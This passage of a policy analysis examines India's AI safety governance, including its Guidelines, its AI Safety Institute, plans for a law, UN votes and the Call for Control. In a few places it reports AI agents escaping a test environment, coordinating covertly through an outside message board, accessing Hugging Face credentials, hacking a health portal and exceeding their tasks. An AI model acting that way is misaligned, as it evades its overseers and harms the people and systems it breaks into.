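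The Guidelines are light-handed, but they treat loss of control seriously, listing it as one of six categories of risk. The committee wrote that AI agents, which can act with little supervision, might require India to rethink its approach to governance, and warned that advanced systems could develop "covert protocols" for working together. Shinde (2026) reports in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* that eight months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and accessed credentials linked to the AI platform Hugging Face.

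The committee's proposed safeguards would not have stopped those agents. The committee recommended human review at critical decision points, audit trails and regular testing, with automatic cut-offs where people would be too slow, as in high-speed trading. An Indian bank or power company could apply these measures to the AI it uses, but OpenAI was still testing the agents itself, and no Indian company had deployed them. The committee's risk categories also do not mention chemical or biological weapons, which India and other governments had named in Seoul.

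The committee wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair a new AI Governance Group and the foreign ministry to be a member. The government followed neither suggestion when it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group. Mint (2026) counts the group as progress in carrying out the Guidelines. It may be progress as a coordinating body, but its chair is the minister who promotes the AI industry.

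### The AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests models for dangers and develops better ways to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first ones around the Bletchley summit in November 2023. India's government consulted companies, academics, civil society and international organisations about its own institute before the end of 2024, according to a reply to parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

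Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before Modi co-chaired the Paris summit. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design in which the IndiaAI Mission hosts the hub, and universities and companies join it to carry out research projects. This design is cheap and uses experts where they already work. It suits research on bias or privacy better than tests of an unreleased frontier model, because a developer will want a permanent team that can keep such a model secure.

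Ravindran's committee later gave the institute many jobs, including testing AI systems, drafting standards, training officials and advising regulators. It would have no power to block a release. Prashant Mali, a technology lawyer quoted by The Free Press Journal, stresses that it could not license frontier models or order a shutdown. Britain's institute can't do either of these things, but it still has influence because developers let it test their models.

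Descriptions of the Indian institute's status have varied ever since:

- **November 2025:** MeitY's Guidelines call it "recently established" and recommend giving it adequate resources.
- **February 2026:** Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary of the same document, lists it among the new institutions that the Guidelines recommend establishing.
- **March 2026:** The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that it is already working to build safety and trust.
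- **May 2026:** MeitY advertises for a director.
- **July 2026:** The government says that it is being established, according to Mali.
- **September 2026:** Shinde reports that the government has established it.
- **October 2026:** Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, expects to add more safety projects after its "formal constitution".
- **November 2026:** Officials tell NDTV that an AI safety institute is "being considered".

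The most likely explanation is that officials use the name for both a programme of research grants, which exists, and an organisation with a director and staff, which the government had not formally set up by October. The officials who spoke to NDTV may also have been referring to a new statutory body. Either way, the institute's status was still unclear 22 months after Vaishnaw announced it.

The IndiaAI Mission originally budgeted only about Rs 20 crore (some $2.5 million) for safety work, 0.2% of its total. Britain initially gave £100 million, about 50 times as much, to the task force that became its AI Safety Institute.

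India also missed the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments compare testing methods. Ten members, including Kenya, founded the network in November 2024, before India had announced an institute. Ravindran's committee wanted the Indian institute to represent the country in the network. Kenya's earlier membership should be slightly uncomfortable for the Indian government, which hopes to bring African countries into agreements on AI safety.

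### The turn towards a law

In November 2025 the committee judged a separate AI law unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks", but it included new laws for emerging capabilities among its long-term actions. In February 2026 the government tightened its existing IT rules to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Those rules cover AI-generated content but not the capabilities of models or agents.

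On 8 October Vaishnaw said the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* lists the paper's five subjects as safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harm mitigation. Much of what Vaishnaw said concerned deepfakes and psychological harm. He expected industry to take "primary responsibility" for the risks. He repeated that law alone could not regulate AI and wanted a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into the technology.

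Krishnan spoke more directly about frontier AI at the same event, the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. The report recommended relying first on voluntary standards and existing laws, and Krishnan noted that India had proposed much the same. But he thought the situation had changed since the World Bank wrote the report, and that the "existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" now. He seemed to accept that his own ministry's approach was out of date, although he still wanted voluntary codes alongside any new rules.

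He also said that regulation had to be considered globally, and that simply restricting an AI model from one country to another "is not regulation", according to NDTV's *Government To Release AI Consultation Paper Within A Month*. This was sharper than his comments on the June order. He was objecting to controls based on nationality, so he could consistently accept a test that applies to every developer.

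Later in October, Vaishnaw said that countries developing major AI ecosystems should work towards common principles for evaluating the technology, even while they compete. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026) notes that he did not specify whether India would get a standalone law, amendments to existing laws or something else.

The November reports point to two rather different laws. NDTV Profit's sources described separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, and its headline mentioned tests before launch. That would break with the Guidelines' rule against regulating the technology itself and revive the idea of a pre-release check, which MeitY had dropped in March 2024. The officials who spoke to NDTV instead listed support for AI development, gaps in existing laws, liability for harm and testing standards. They wanted to avoid an entirely new regulatory structure. The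 testing standards might cover frontier models, or equally applications such as chatbots in banks.

MeitY missed Vaishnaw's early-November deadline for the consultation paper and still had not published it late that month. Officials told NDTV that other ministries would see the paper before the public did. Sources told NDTV Profit that it might appear in December, with 60 days for comments, and that the government might introduce a bill in parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from the end of January to early April. If the paper came out in mid-December, comments would close in mid-February, leaving less than two months to revise and introduce a bill. This is feasible if a draft already exists, as those sources claim, but a later date looks more likely.

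Indian experts disagree about whether the delay matters. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the country needs a robust AI law soon and that using rules for online platforms as a stopgap cannot last. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the think tank The Dialogue, thinks India is right to take its time because sectoral regulators are already responding to the risks they see. The securities regulator, for example, now requires investment advisers to tell clients how much they use AI and holds them responsible for the decisions.

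Rizvi's argument works for familiar uses of AI but not for frontier models. In October the telecom regulator proposed holding phone companies directly accountable for failures in any AI they use, including outside vendors' systems, Hindustan Times reported. Such a rule would give phone companies a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but they could hardly find out whether an American model can deceive its testers. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Shinde that frontier AI needs an independent regulator able to demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. If the new law creates one, India will have adopted a mild form of restraint in its own market before any treaty requires it.

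### Who would do the testing

Such a regulator would need experienced testers. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that no Indian organisation exists solely to test models for Indian users and publish independent results. CERT-In has been using Mythos to look for flaws in other software, which will have taught its staff something about what the model can do but is not an independent assessment of its dangers. The article adds that military officers want to know whether Indian-made models are suitable for their use, and that the company selling a system should not be the only one to check it.

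Another concern in the article is that India will have to follow rules set by others. Frontier companies are starting to agree on common safety standards, and the leading foreign institutes will probably endorse them. A government that can't repeat the tests has to trust the results. If India trained its own testers, it could also weaken one premise of the containment objection, that the leaders in AI write the rules.

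Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reports a complaint by Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, that India has not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

Vatsa's claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2024, researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, a benchmark for social bias in Indian settings. The government's telecom standards body has issued a voluntary standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems and is working on another for robustness. Indian officials count fairness as part of safety, and caste or religious bias can do serious harm there.

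Vatsa also said that Indian models do not use independently developed Indian benchmarks, and this claim has more support. The Guidelines list 26 AI standards from the Bureau of Indian Standards, all Indian editions of international documents. Even Sarvam AI's own Indian-language test depended on American models.

The government has funded some research. It chose eight projects in the first round, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on 'AI Governance Guidelines Development' completed, over 100 suggestions received* (2025), and Shrivastava counted 13 in October 2026. The projects include work on explaining how a model reached a decision, auditing algorithms and protecting privacy. IIT Jodhpur, Vatsa's university, is working on machine unlearning, which removes chosen information from a trained model. The Press Information Bureau (2025) presented this work mainly as a matter of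 privacy and ethical auditing, but developers might also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge.

Most of this work would help an Indian regulator deal with unfair or unreliable systems, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or could escape its developer's control. Ravindran's committee noted that safety tests need processors and representative data. The IndiaAI Mission has spare processors, so computing doesn't explain the gap. Experienced evaluators and access to models that foreign companies keep on their own computers are harder to get.

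Indian testers would have the clearest advantage in languages. They could translate dangerous requests that a model refuses in English into Tamil, Bengali and Hindi, and measure how often it still refuses. The work requires fluent speakers more than a frontier laboratory, and the results would also be useful in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, which share some of these languages. American developers have a reason to cooperate, since several promised in New Delhi to improve this kind of testing. A small team could begin with models already on sale, without waiting for a law or for a developer to share an unreleased model.

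## How India answers proposals for binding limits

Nobody has yet asked India to sign a binding limit on frontier AI, so the best evidence of how it would respond is its reaction to texts that pointed towards one. The longest record concerns military AI, where limits would apply to India's own forces. India opposed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained on a second in 2024 and supported a third in 2025. It has proposed rules of its own for civilian AI, but it was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control in September 2026, even though the mandatory tests in the Call would apply mainly to foreign companies.

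### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a person choosing each one. On 1 November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee held its first vote on a resolution about these weapons. The resolution stressed an urgent need to address the dangers, including an arms race, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, but it banned nothing. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). India voted against it with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, while China abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4, and CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists India among the four.

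India abstained on each of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, including the request for a report, before voting against the whole text in committee. It apparently objected more to the resolution's existence than to any of its provisions.

India's usual explanation is that governments already have a better place to discuss autonomous weapons: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there for years, and it decides by consensus. Shortly before the 2023 vote, India told the committee that it was a party to all five of the treaty's protocols and fully committed to their humanitarian principles (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Statement by India during the thematic debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2023).

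A preference for the CCW does not fully explain the vote. The United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Poland told the same meeting that they also preferred the CCW, and all of them voted in favour. The American delegate even opposed any parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a treaty. Brazil's delegate, without naming anyone, suggested that countries hoping to develop these weapons are reluctant because they want to know what they can do before accepting strict rules. This probably describes India fairly well, since it has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

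The vote also separated India from the countries it claims to speak for. Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil voted in favour, as did Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Bhutan, Sri Lanka and the Maldives. Egypt also supported the resolution, and its argument reversed the containment objection that leading powers want limits in order to stay ahead. Its delegate said that some states resisted fair international rules because they wrongly believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in these technologies. By that reasoning, a country that is behind should want a treaty.

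In November 2024 India changed its vote to an abstention. It objected to parallel processes as a duplication of effort, and to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2024). India also voted against two paragraphs of the preamble, one because it considered human rights law and criminal law outside the committee's subject. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the resolution provided for open consultations in New York but not for treaty negotiations, which a few countries, notably the United States, had strongly opposed.

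A year later India voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. Its only remaining recorded objection to the wording was about human rights law, on which it abstained. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, still calls the CCW the right forum. It notes that the expert group is drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or something weaker.

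These three votes are the closest thing to a record of how India negotiates over limits on AI. They show that India can change its position within two years when the sponsors change the text. Its main demand, to keep the subject in a body that works by consensus, is less encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. Russia takes part in that body, and told the 2023 meeting that it opposed any binding instrument on these weapons and any moratorium. A delegation that wanted to obstruct a treaty while appearing cooperative would have made the same demand as India.

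India has, however, accepted binding limits under the CCW. One of the protocols bans lasers designed to blind people. Governments agreed to it in 1995, before armies had begun to use such lasers. Another restricts landmines, and India says it has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find. It has not joined the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, citing the defence needs of countries with long borders. Nor has it joined the Arms Trade Treaty, though it says its export controls already meet that treaty's aims. India seems most willing to accept a military limit when it has had a veto over the wording and the result leaves its army enough freedom to act.

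### Other texts on military AI

In 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. Both texts are voluntary and favour human responsibility for the use of force. India endorsed neither, and does not appear to have formally explained either decision. Its UN statements suggest that it dislikes initiatives outside the established forum. That would be a weak reason not to endorse these texts, because neither opened negotiations that could compete with the expert group.

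India was more accommodating in December 2025, when the General Assembly passed two further resolutions. One, on AI in the military domain, arranged informal exchanges among governments and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, while India neither opposed it nor abstained. The other demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, but India, China and Pakistan did not.

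General Assembly resolutions do not bind members on such matters, so India risked little. But these votes show that India does not automatically follow Washington on AI, even when the issue involves its own arsenal.

### India's own proposals

On civilian AI, India has mostly gone along with the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose rules. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said that India was committed to a safe, secure, trustworthy and inclusive AI future, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Five months earlier, the Summit Declaration had omitted both "safe" and "inclusive". Singh's use of them at a UN meeting that the Trump administration disliked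 supports the view that Washington was more responsible than India for removing them.

Modi had gone further at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, where he called for a global compact on AI. He wanted it to include effective human oversight, safety built into the design of systems, transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said people must keep final responsibility for decisions.

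Modi's prohibitions would apply to people who misuse AI, whereas restraint would apply to those who develop or release it. The prohibitions match India's domestic preference for regulating applications, and few governments would defend the uses he named. Oversight and safety by design could apply to frontier developers, depending on what a compact required. Modi did not propose a threshold, an inspector or a penalty, so it is unclear whether he meant a treaty or another declaration.

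His government did not take the idea far. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and took over the G20 presidency the next month, so the group was no longer a promising place for a compact. India's own AI summit in February was the obvious alternative, but the Summit Declaration contains no prohibitions. India may have concluded that the Americans would not sign a declaration that included them. It may have given up the proposal so easily because it was bargaining, or because it had never expected more from the proposal than a good speech.

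### The calls to slow down

The debate changed in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10%. A few days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They wanted companies and governments to coordinate, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

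On 17 September, Vaishnaw said that regulation plays a role in every new technology and that the government was working with industry to find the right kind. He also thought it much easier to imagine how to make nuclear technology safe than how to make AI safe, because nuclear technology is physical. In October, however, he offered the nuclear industry as a model for agreeing on rules.

MeitY gave its fullest answer on 21 September, through unnamed sources who spoke to the Press Trust of India (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). Asked whether India was considering slowing AI, they said the country was "not at the frontier end of it" and had no reason to pause its research. India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models, they said, and wanted applications and models that worked for its people. They were concerned about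 safety, and said companies already had to report incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks. The ministry was tightening the rules on how soon companies must report and what they must include.

The sources were answering a question about India's own research. They did not say that other countries' companies should continue at full speed, and one of them said "the issue is coming up with frontier models", which is also what advocates of restraint see as the problem.

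### The Call for Control

On the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control in New York, during the UN General Assembly. The full text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes one demand of companies, one of governments and one of UN members. The table compares these demands with India's record.

| Demand | What India had already said or done | What might still worry India |
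|---|---|---|
| Companies should adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators | Modi called for a protocol for testing frontier AI in 2023 | Foreign evaluators could one day test Indian models |
| Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation | MeitY was tightening its own incident reporting, and India regularly demands wider access | Reports could reveal weaknesses in Indian networks |
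| UN members should explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds | India agreed in Seoul to help identify thresholds | Inspections, and American opposition |

Signing would have committed India to little. The Call is a statement by political leaders, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no UN agency, testing regime or specific threshold. Governments would still have to negotiate all of these. The Straits Times adds that the text does not explicitly propose a slowdown. The ministry's statement that India had no need to pause would therefore not answer the Call, even if the sources had been asked about it.

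The Call's first list had 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Union. India was absent, but so were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia. Absence is therefore weak evidence of hostility to the idea. The Call stayed open to other leaders, and by about 1 October the number of countries had risen to 28. A lawyer writing in The Indian Express was then urging India to join, which shows that it still had not. The government does not appear to have explained why.

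The list of signatories is still awkward for India. South Africa and Türkiye had not endorsed the Summit Declaration, which imposed no obligations, but both signed a text that calls for mandatory testing and verification, and so did Kenya. These three cases don't support the assumption that stronger language drives developing countries away. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates had abstained on the 2023 autonomous weapons resolution, so a government can be cautious about limits on its army and still accept limits on frontier companies.

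India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke about AI in New York the next day. He warned that the technology must not create new divides, and he urged developing countries to use their existing platforms to ensure that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reported. He also wanted them to share their own AI tools and frameworks. In these remarks he neither supported nor criticised the Call.

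The Call already met much of Jaishankar's concern. Its signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". He could have quoted this development claim in a document about restraint as a success for the Global South. He could also fairly have said that it was only a phrase, because no signatory promised any computing power. Four days later, in the speech where he defended each country's freedom to create its own models, he warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias and eroding mutual respect, IANS reported. These harms are real but differ from those that had alarmed the signatories.

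### Does being behind the frontier justify staying out?

The ministry's sources relied on two premises, that the danger comes from frontier models and that India does not build them. If both are true, an Indian pause would barely reduce the danger, and India has no duty to stop work on a crop adviser or a translation model because OpenAI has lost control of an agent. But neither premise is a reason for India to oppose limits on OpenAI or stay neutral about them, since such limits would do little harm to Indian developers.

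Being behind in AI also does not protect India, and AI agents have broken into Indian systems. Australia has no frontier developer either, but an OpenAI model hacked its health portal, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call. A country that imports its frontier AI and whose networks are open to other people's agents has more to gain from testing before release than one that can inspect the models at home.

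A stronger argument for indifference is economic. India's IT and business services industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and foreign companies' technology centres there employ around 2.36 million people. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research, an advisory firm, told CNA that clients now expect faster work at lower cost. If Indian providers fall behind, clients could move the work to foreign competitors or do it themselves with AI.

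Ghosh gives a good reason for Indian companies not to slow down alone, but it doesn't apply to a limit on frontier models, because their competitors would have to wait for the same models. Such a limit might also help Indian workers. Ghosh says that Indian technology companies already hire fewer graduates as AI takes over testing, maintenance and basic coding, the jobs in which young employees used to learn the trade. Slower frontier development would give the industry more time to find another way to train them. This benefit is uncertain, because clients might still use existing models to automate some of the work themselves, but Indian officials could argue for a limit on purely domestic grounds.

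Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India raised a different objection, telling CNA that the countries and companies building the most powerful models have largely shaped the debate. She thinks the more pertinent question for India and much of the Global South is how to use AI in farming, education and public services. She is probably right about what matters most to Indian ministers day to day. Ministers who care mostly about farming can still sign a statement about frontier testing, but they may never make it a priority.

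### The talks between Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The next round of the dialogue is due in November. India was not part of these talks, which involved the two governments that could do most to restrain frontier AI development.

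Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, told a telecoms conference in New Delhi on 7 October that the consultations that produce AI regulations should include India, "one of the leaders of Global South", along with other countries, Ayush reported. He also said there was a dire need for proper rules, citing Anthropic's Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

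Shrivastava's complaint concerns only the second premise of the containment objection, that the leaders write the rules. A government could make the same complaint whether it wants better rules or none. The complaint was also a little early, because Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about incidents but had not yet drafted any regulations. Still, it would be reasonable for India to speak up before they do.

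India's absence from the Call is harder to reconcile with the complaint. Sixteen days earlier, Finland and Norway had asked for an institution in which all UN members could help set standards. If India's grievance is that two countries will decide for everyone, their proposal is one of the few remedies. The Call gave India no seat in the US-China talks, and Shrivastava, who runs a domestic programme, may have had no part in the decision about signing. Even so, support from more governments would make it harder for Washington and Beijing to present their own rules as the only option.

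### Why India held back

Fear of precedent is the explanation with the longest history. India has often treated a harmless-looking text as the first step towards an unwelcome one. In November 2026, India and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution on regional arms control that 180 countries supported. The resolution, which Pakistan and Belarus sponsored, would have had a UN commission develop principles for regional agreements. India's delegate said its security concerns extend beyond its own region, according to Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?*. India did not want to help create principles that others might later apply to South Asia.

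An international body that verifies what happens inside AI laboratories could raise similar worries. Inspectors might start with American companies and later ask to see an Indian data centre, perhaps one that also serves the armed forces. India has handled such worries at the United Nations by abstaining on a paragraph, recording an objection and voting for the rest. Leaders can only sign a joint statement or decline it. However, the Call commits governments only to "explore" an institution, and India had already accepted the idea of capability thresholds in Seoul. Concern about precedent could explain why India wanted to negotiate the third demand, but it is a less convincing reason to avoid the whole document.

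Relations with Washington provide a more immediate motive. The Indian Express reported that the US government has rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". At the end of September, Washington preferred a voluntary accord with American companies. India was still seeking access to Mythos, which depended partly on US approval, and also had trade and chips to discuss. Endorsing a new UN institution in the week of the Trump-Xi meeting might have seemed an unnecessary risk.

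Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates risked American displeasure and signed, although all three belong to Pax Silica and want American technology as much as India does. India had also taken a different position from the United States on military AI nine months earlier. If fear of American displeasure kept India from signing, it must have thought itself more exposed than these three countries. That is possible after the Mythos dispute, but it would weaken India's claim to strategic autonomy.

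It is hard to assess whether India was excluded from the drafting, because Finland and Norway have not published an account of whom they consulted. Indian governments like to help write international texts, and may find it undignified to sign one that others wrote. The practical obstacles to signing were small. Jaishankar was in New York that week, and foreign ministers had signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so Modi did not have to attend. The invitation is still open, and not accepting it weakens any complaint by India that it was left out.

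Low priority may be the most important explanation. MeitY controls AI policy and cares mainly about adoption, while the foreign ministry handles statements of this kind but has no seat in the main coordinating group. Neither has much to gain from pushing a Nordic initiative through several offices in a few days. Neglect would also explain the silence afterwards, because a government with a serious objection usually makes it known. Domestic opinion was not hostile either. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that week on a renewed debate over whether India itself needed binding oversight and independent testing.

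The sponsors could easily find out which explanation is right by inviting India to help draft the proposed institution's mandate, with a guarantee that verification would cover only models above an agreed threshold. If India had stayed out over precedent or authorship, it would have good reason to accept. If it was worried about Washington, it would probably praise the idea and wait for the Americans. If nobody in New Delhi had given the matter much thought, an invitation addressed to the prime minister's office might get officials to consider it.

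## Whether other developing countries follow India

An Indian signature on the Call for Control would matter most if other governments then signed too. Both the bridge reading and the amplifier reading assume that India influences other governments in this way. That influence is hard to measure because developing countries often agree with India for reasons of their own. Some evidence comes from BRICS, where India has helped negotiate two texts on AI, and from occasions when other governments chose differently from India.

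### What BRICS leaders have asked for

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's membership is ambiguous. In July 2025, with Brazil in the chair, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. In its opening, they asked for governance that would reduce "potential risks" and serve every country, particularly those in the Global South. They also wanted it to respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks.

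BRICS leaders wanted open-source AI, global sharing of technology and governance led by the United Nations, according to *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). Maiva D'Auria, on the Brazilian chairmanship's website, adds that they claimed a right for every country to develop AI as well as use it. This is almost purely a development claim. A government could cite the statement's passage on national frameworks to refuse foreign testers, but it could equally write an agreed test into its own law, so the passage doesn't rule out restraint.

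Fourteen months later the leaders met in New Delhi, with India in the chair, and adopted the BRICS Declaration. Its main sentence on AI, quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible while ensuring "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and again to mitigate "potential risks". The leaders also promised to implement the Rio statement.

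They mostly named familiar dangers, such as cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes, but they also worried that AI models could misrepresent cultures poorly covered in training data. The passages in Mint and in The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) do not mention loss of control, capability thresholds or testing before release. Yet nine days later South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, which covers all three. The BRICS Declaration is therefore a poor guide to how much restraint its members would accept.

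### Whose wording it was

Some of the BRICS Declaration's language on AI almost certainly came from India. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) summarises the seven themes of India's February summit, and the declaration's main sentence on AI covers at least five of them: access to AI resources, trustworthy AI, science, energy efficiency, and "economic growth and social good". The last phrase is the exact title of one of the summit's themes.

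An earlier text supports attributing the language to India. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers were divided over the war in the Middle East and could not agree a joint communiqué, so India issued a chair's statement instead. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) shows that this statement already contained similar language on AI. India has more control over a chair's statement than over a joint text, and the other governments accepted much the same language in September. This is good evidence that India can influence how a group describes AI, as Tran's theory predicts. But the other members already wanted growth and wider access, so none had to change its position to accept the sentence.

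The Summit Declaration in February left out "safety", "risk" and "inclusive". The BRICS text, negotiated seven months later under India's chairmanship and without the United States, included all three ideas. This makes it more likely that India dropped them from the Declaration to satisfy Washington. But India may not have pushed to restore them, since Brazil had already put similar language in the Rio statement.

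China also influenced the declaration. Paragraph 7 of the text reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) commits the leaders to reforming global governance through "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Chinese diplomats have used this phrase for years, notably about the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The leaders congratulated India on its AI summit and also praised China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Their call for a "sovereign and self-reliant" digital ecosystem is harder to attribute to either country, because Modi and Xi Jinping both make speeches about self-reliance.

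Brazil's contribution may be the most substantial, since the leaders promised to implement the Rio document. Brazil also drew in countries that are not full BRICS members. D'Auria reports that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, all BRICS partners, endorsed the Rio statement on AI. Malaysia did not endorse India's Summit Declaration the following year.

The Indian government has also claimed some credit for the Rio texts. Its magazine, New India Samachar (2025), listed points Modi raised in Rio alongside their "impact" on the BRICS declaration. According to IBEF, a trade-promotion body set up by India's commerce ministry, Modi asked members to work together on responsible frameworks for AI and on standards to ensure transparency and prevent misuse of digital content. But negotiators usually settle a summit text before the leaders speak, so a leader's speech may match the text because he already knows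 what is in it.

Other BRICS meetings in India's year as chair also emphasized access to AI. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), the forum complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". In October, members of the BRICS countries' parliaments called for equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). A host has a lot of control over the topics of such meetings, so they are better evidence of India's priorities than of whether other countries follow it.

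### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts 10 African and 12 Asian members, along with Russia, Brazil and others. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car website Supercar Blondie, has a full list that matches these regional totals.

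The organisation is based in Shanghai and is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its founding agreement contains the same "extensive consultation" formula. It is expected to work on technical standards, safety frameworks and technology sharing, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). It could therefore become a place to negotiate restraint, though its founders have not agreed any limit on frontier models.

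India did not join, and the government does not appear to have explained why. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that security concerns and India's alignments were the reasons, and warns that staying out could isolate India. Other plausible reasons are that Pakistan is a founding member and that China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade. India had also joined Pax Silica in February, and joining a Shanghai-based organisation might have been awkward to explain to Washington while India was asking for access to Mythos.

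"Isolation" is too strong a word for now. Six BRICS members joined the Chinese organisation, but Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates stayed out, as India did. None of India's smaller South Asian neighbours joined either. Their absence is only weak evidence of Indian influence, because most of the world's countries didn't join. Bangladesh, in particular, is unlikely to have stayed out to please India, since in September it declined to send a government representative to the BRICS summit in New Delhi.

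### What the rivalry with China costs India

At the New Delhi summit, Xi invited BRICS members to join the new organisation and proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, which would help members build and use large language models. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) infers that India and other members had not fully embraced the proposal, because the BRICS Declaration did not include it. But by the article's own dates, the leaders released the declaration on Saturday and Xi made the proposal on Sunday, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone rejected it.

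India's response was noncommittal. Foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal said it was up to member countries to decide the direction of the proposals, according to ETV Bharat's *Up To BRICS States* (2026). China takes over the chair in 2027 and could bring them back, as The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* notes. BRICS decides by consensus, so India could then block the plan or ask for changes, but other members that want the Chinese models might resent this.

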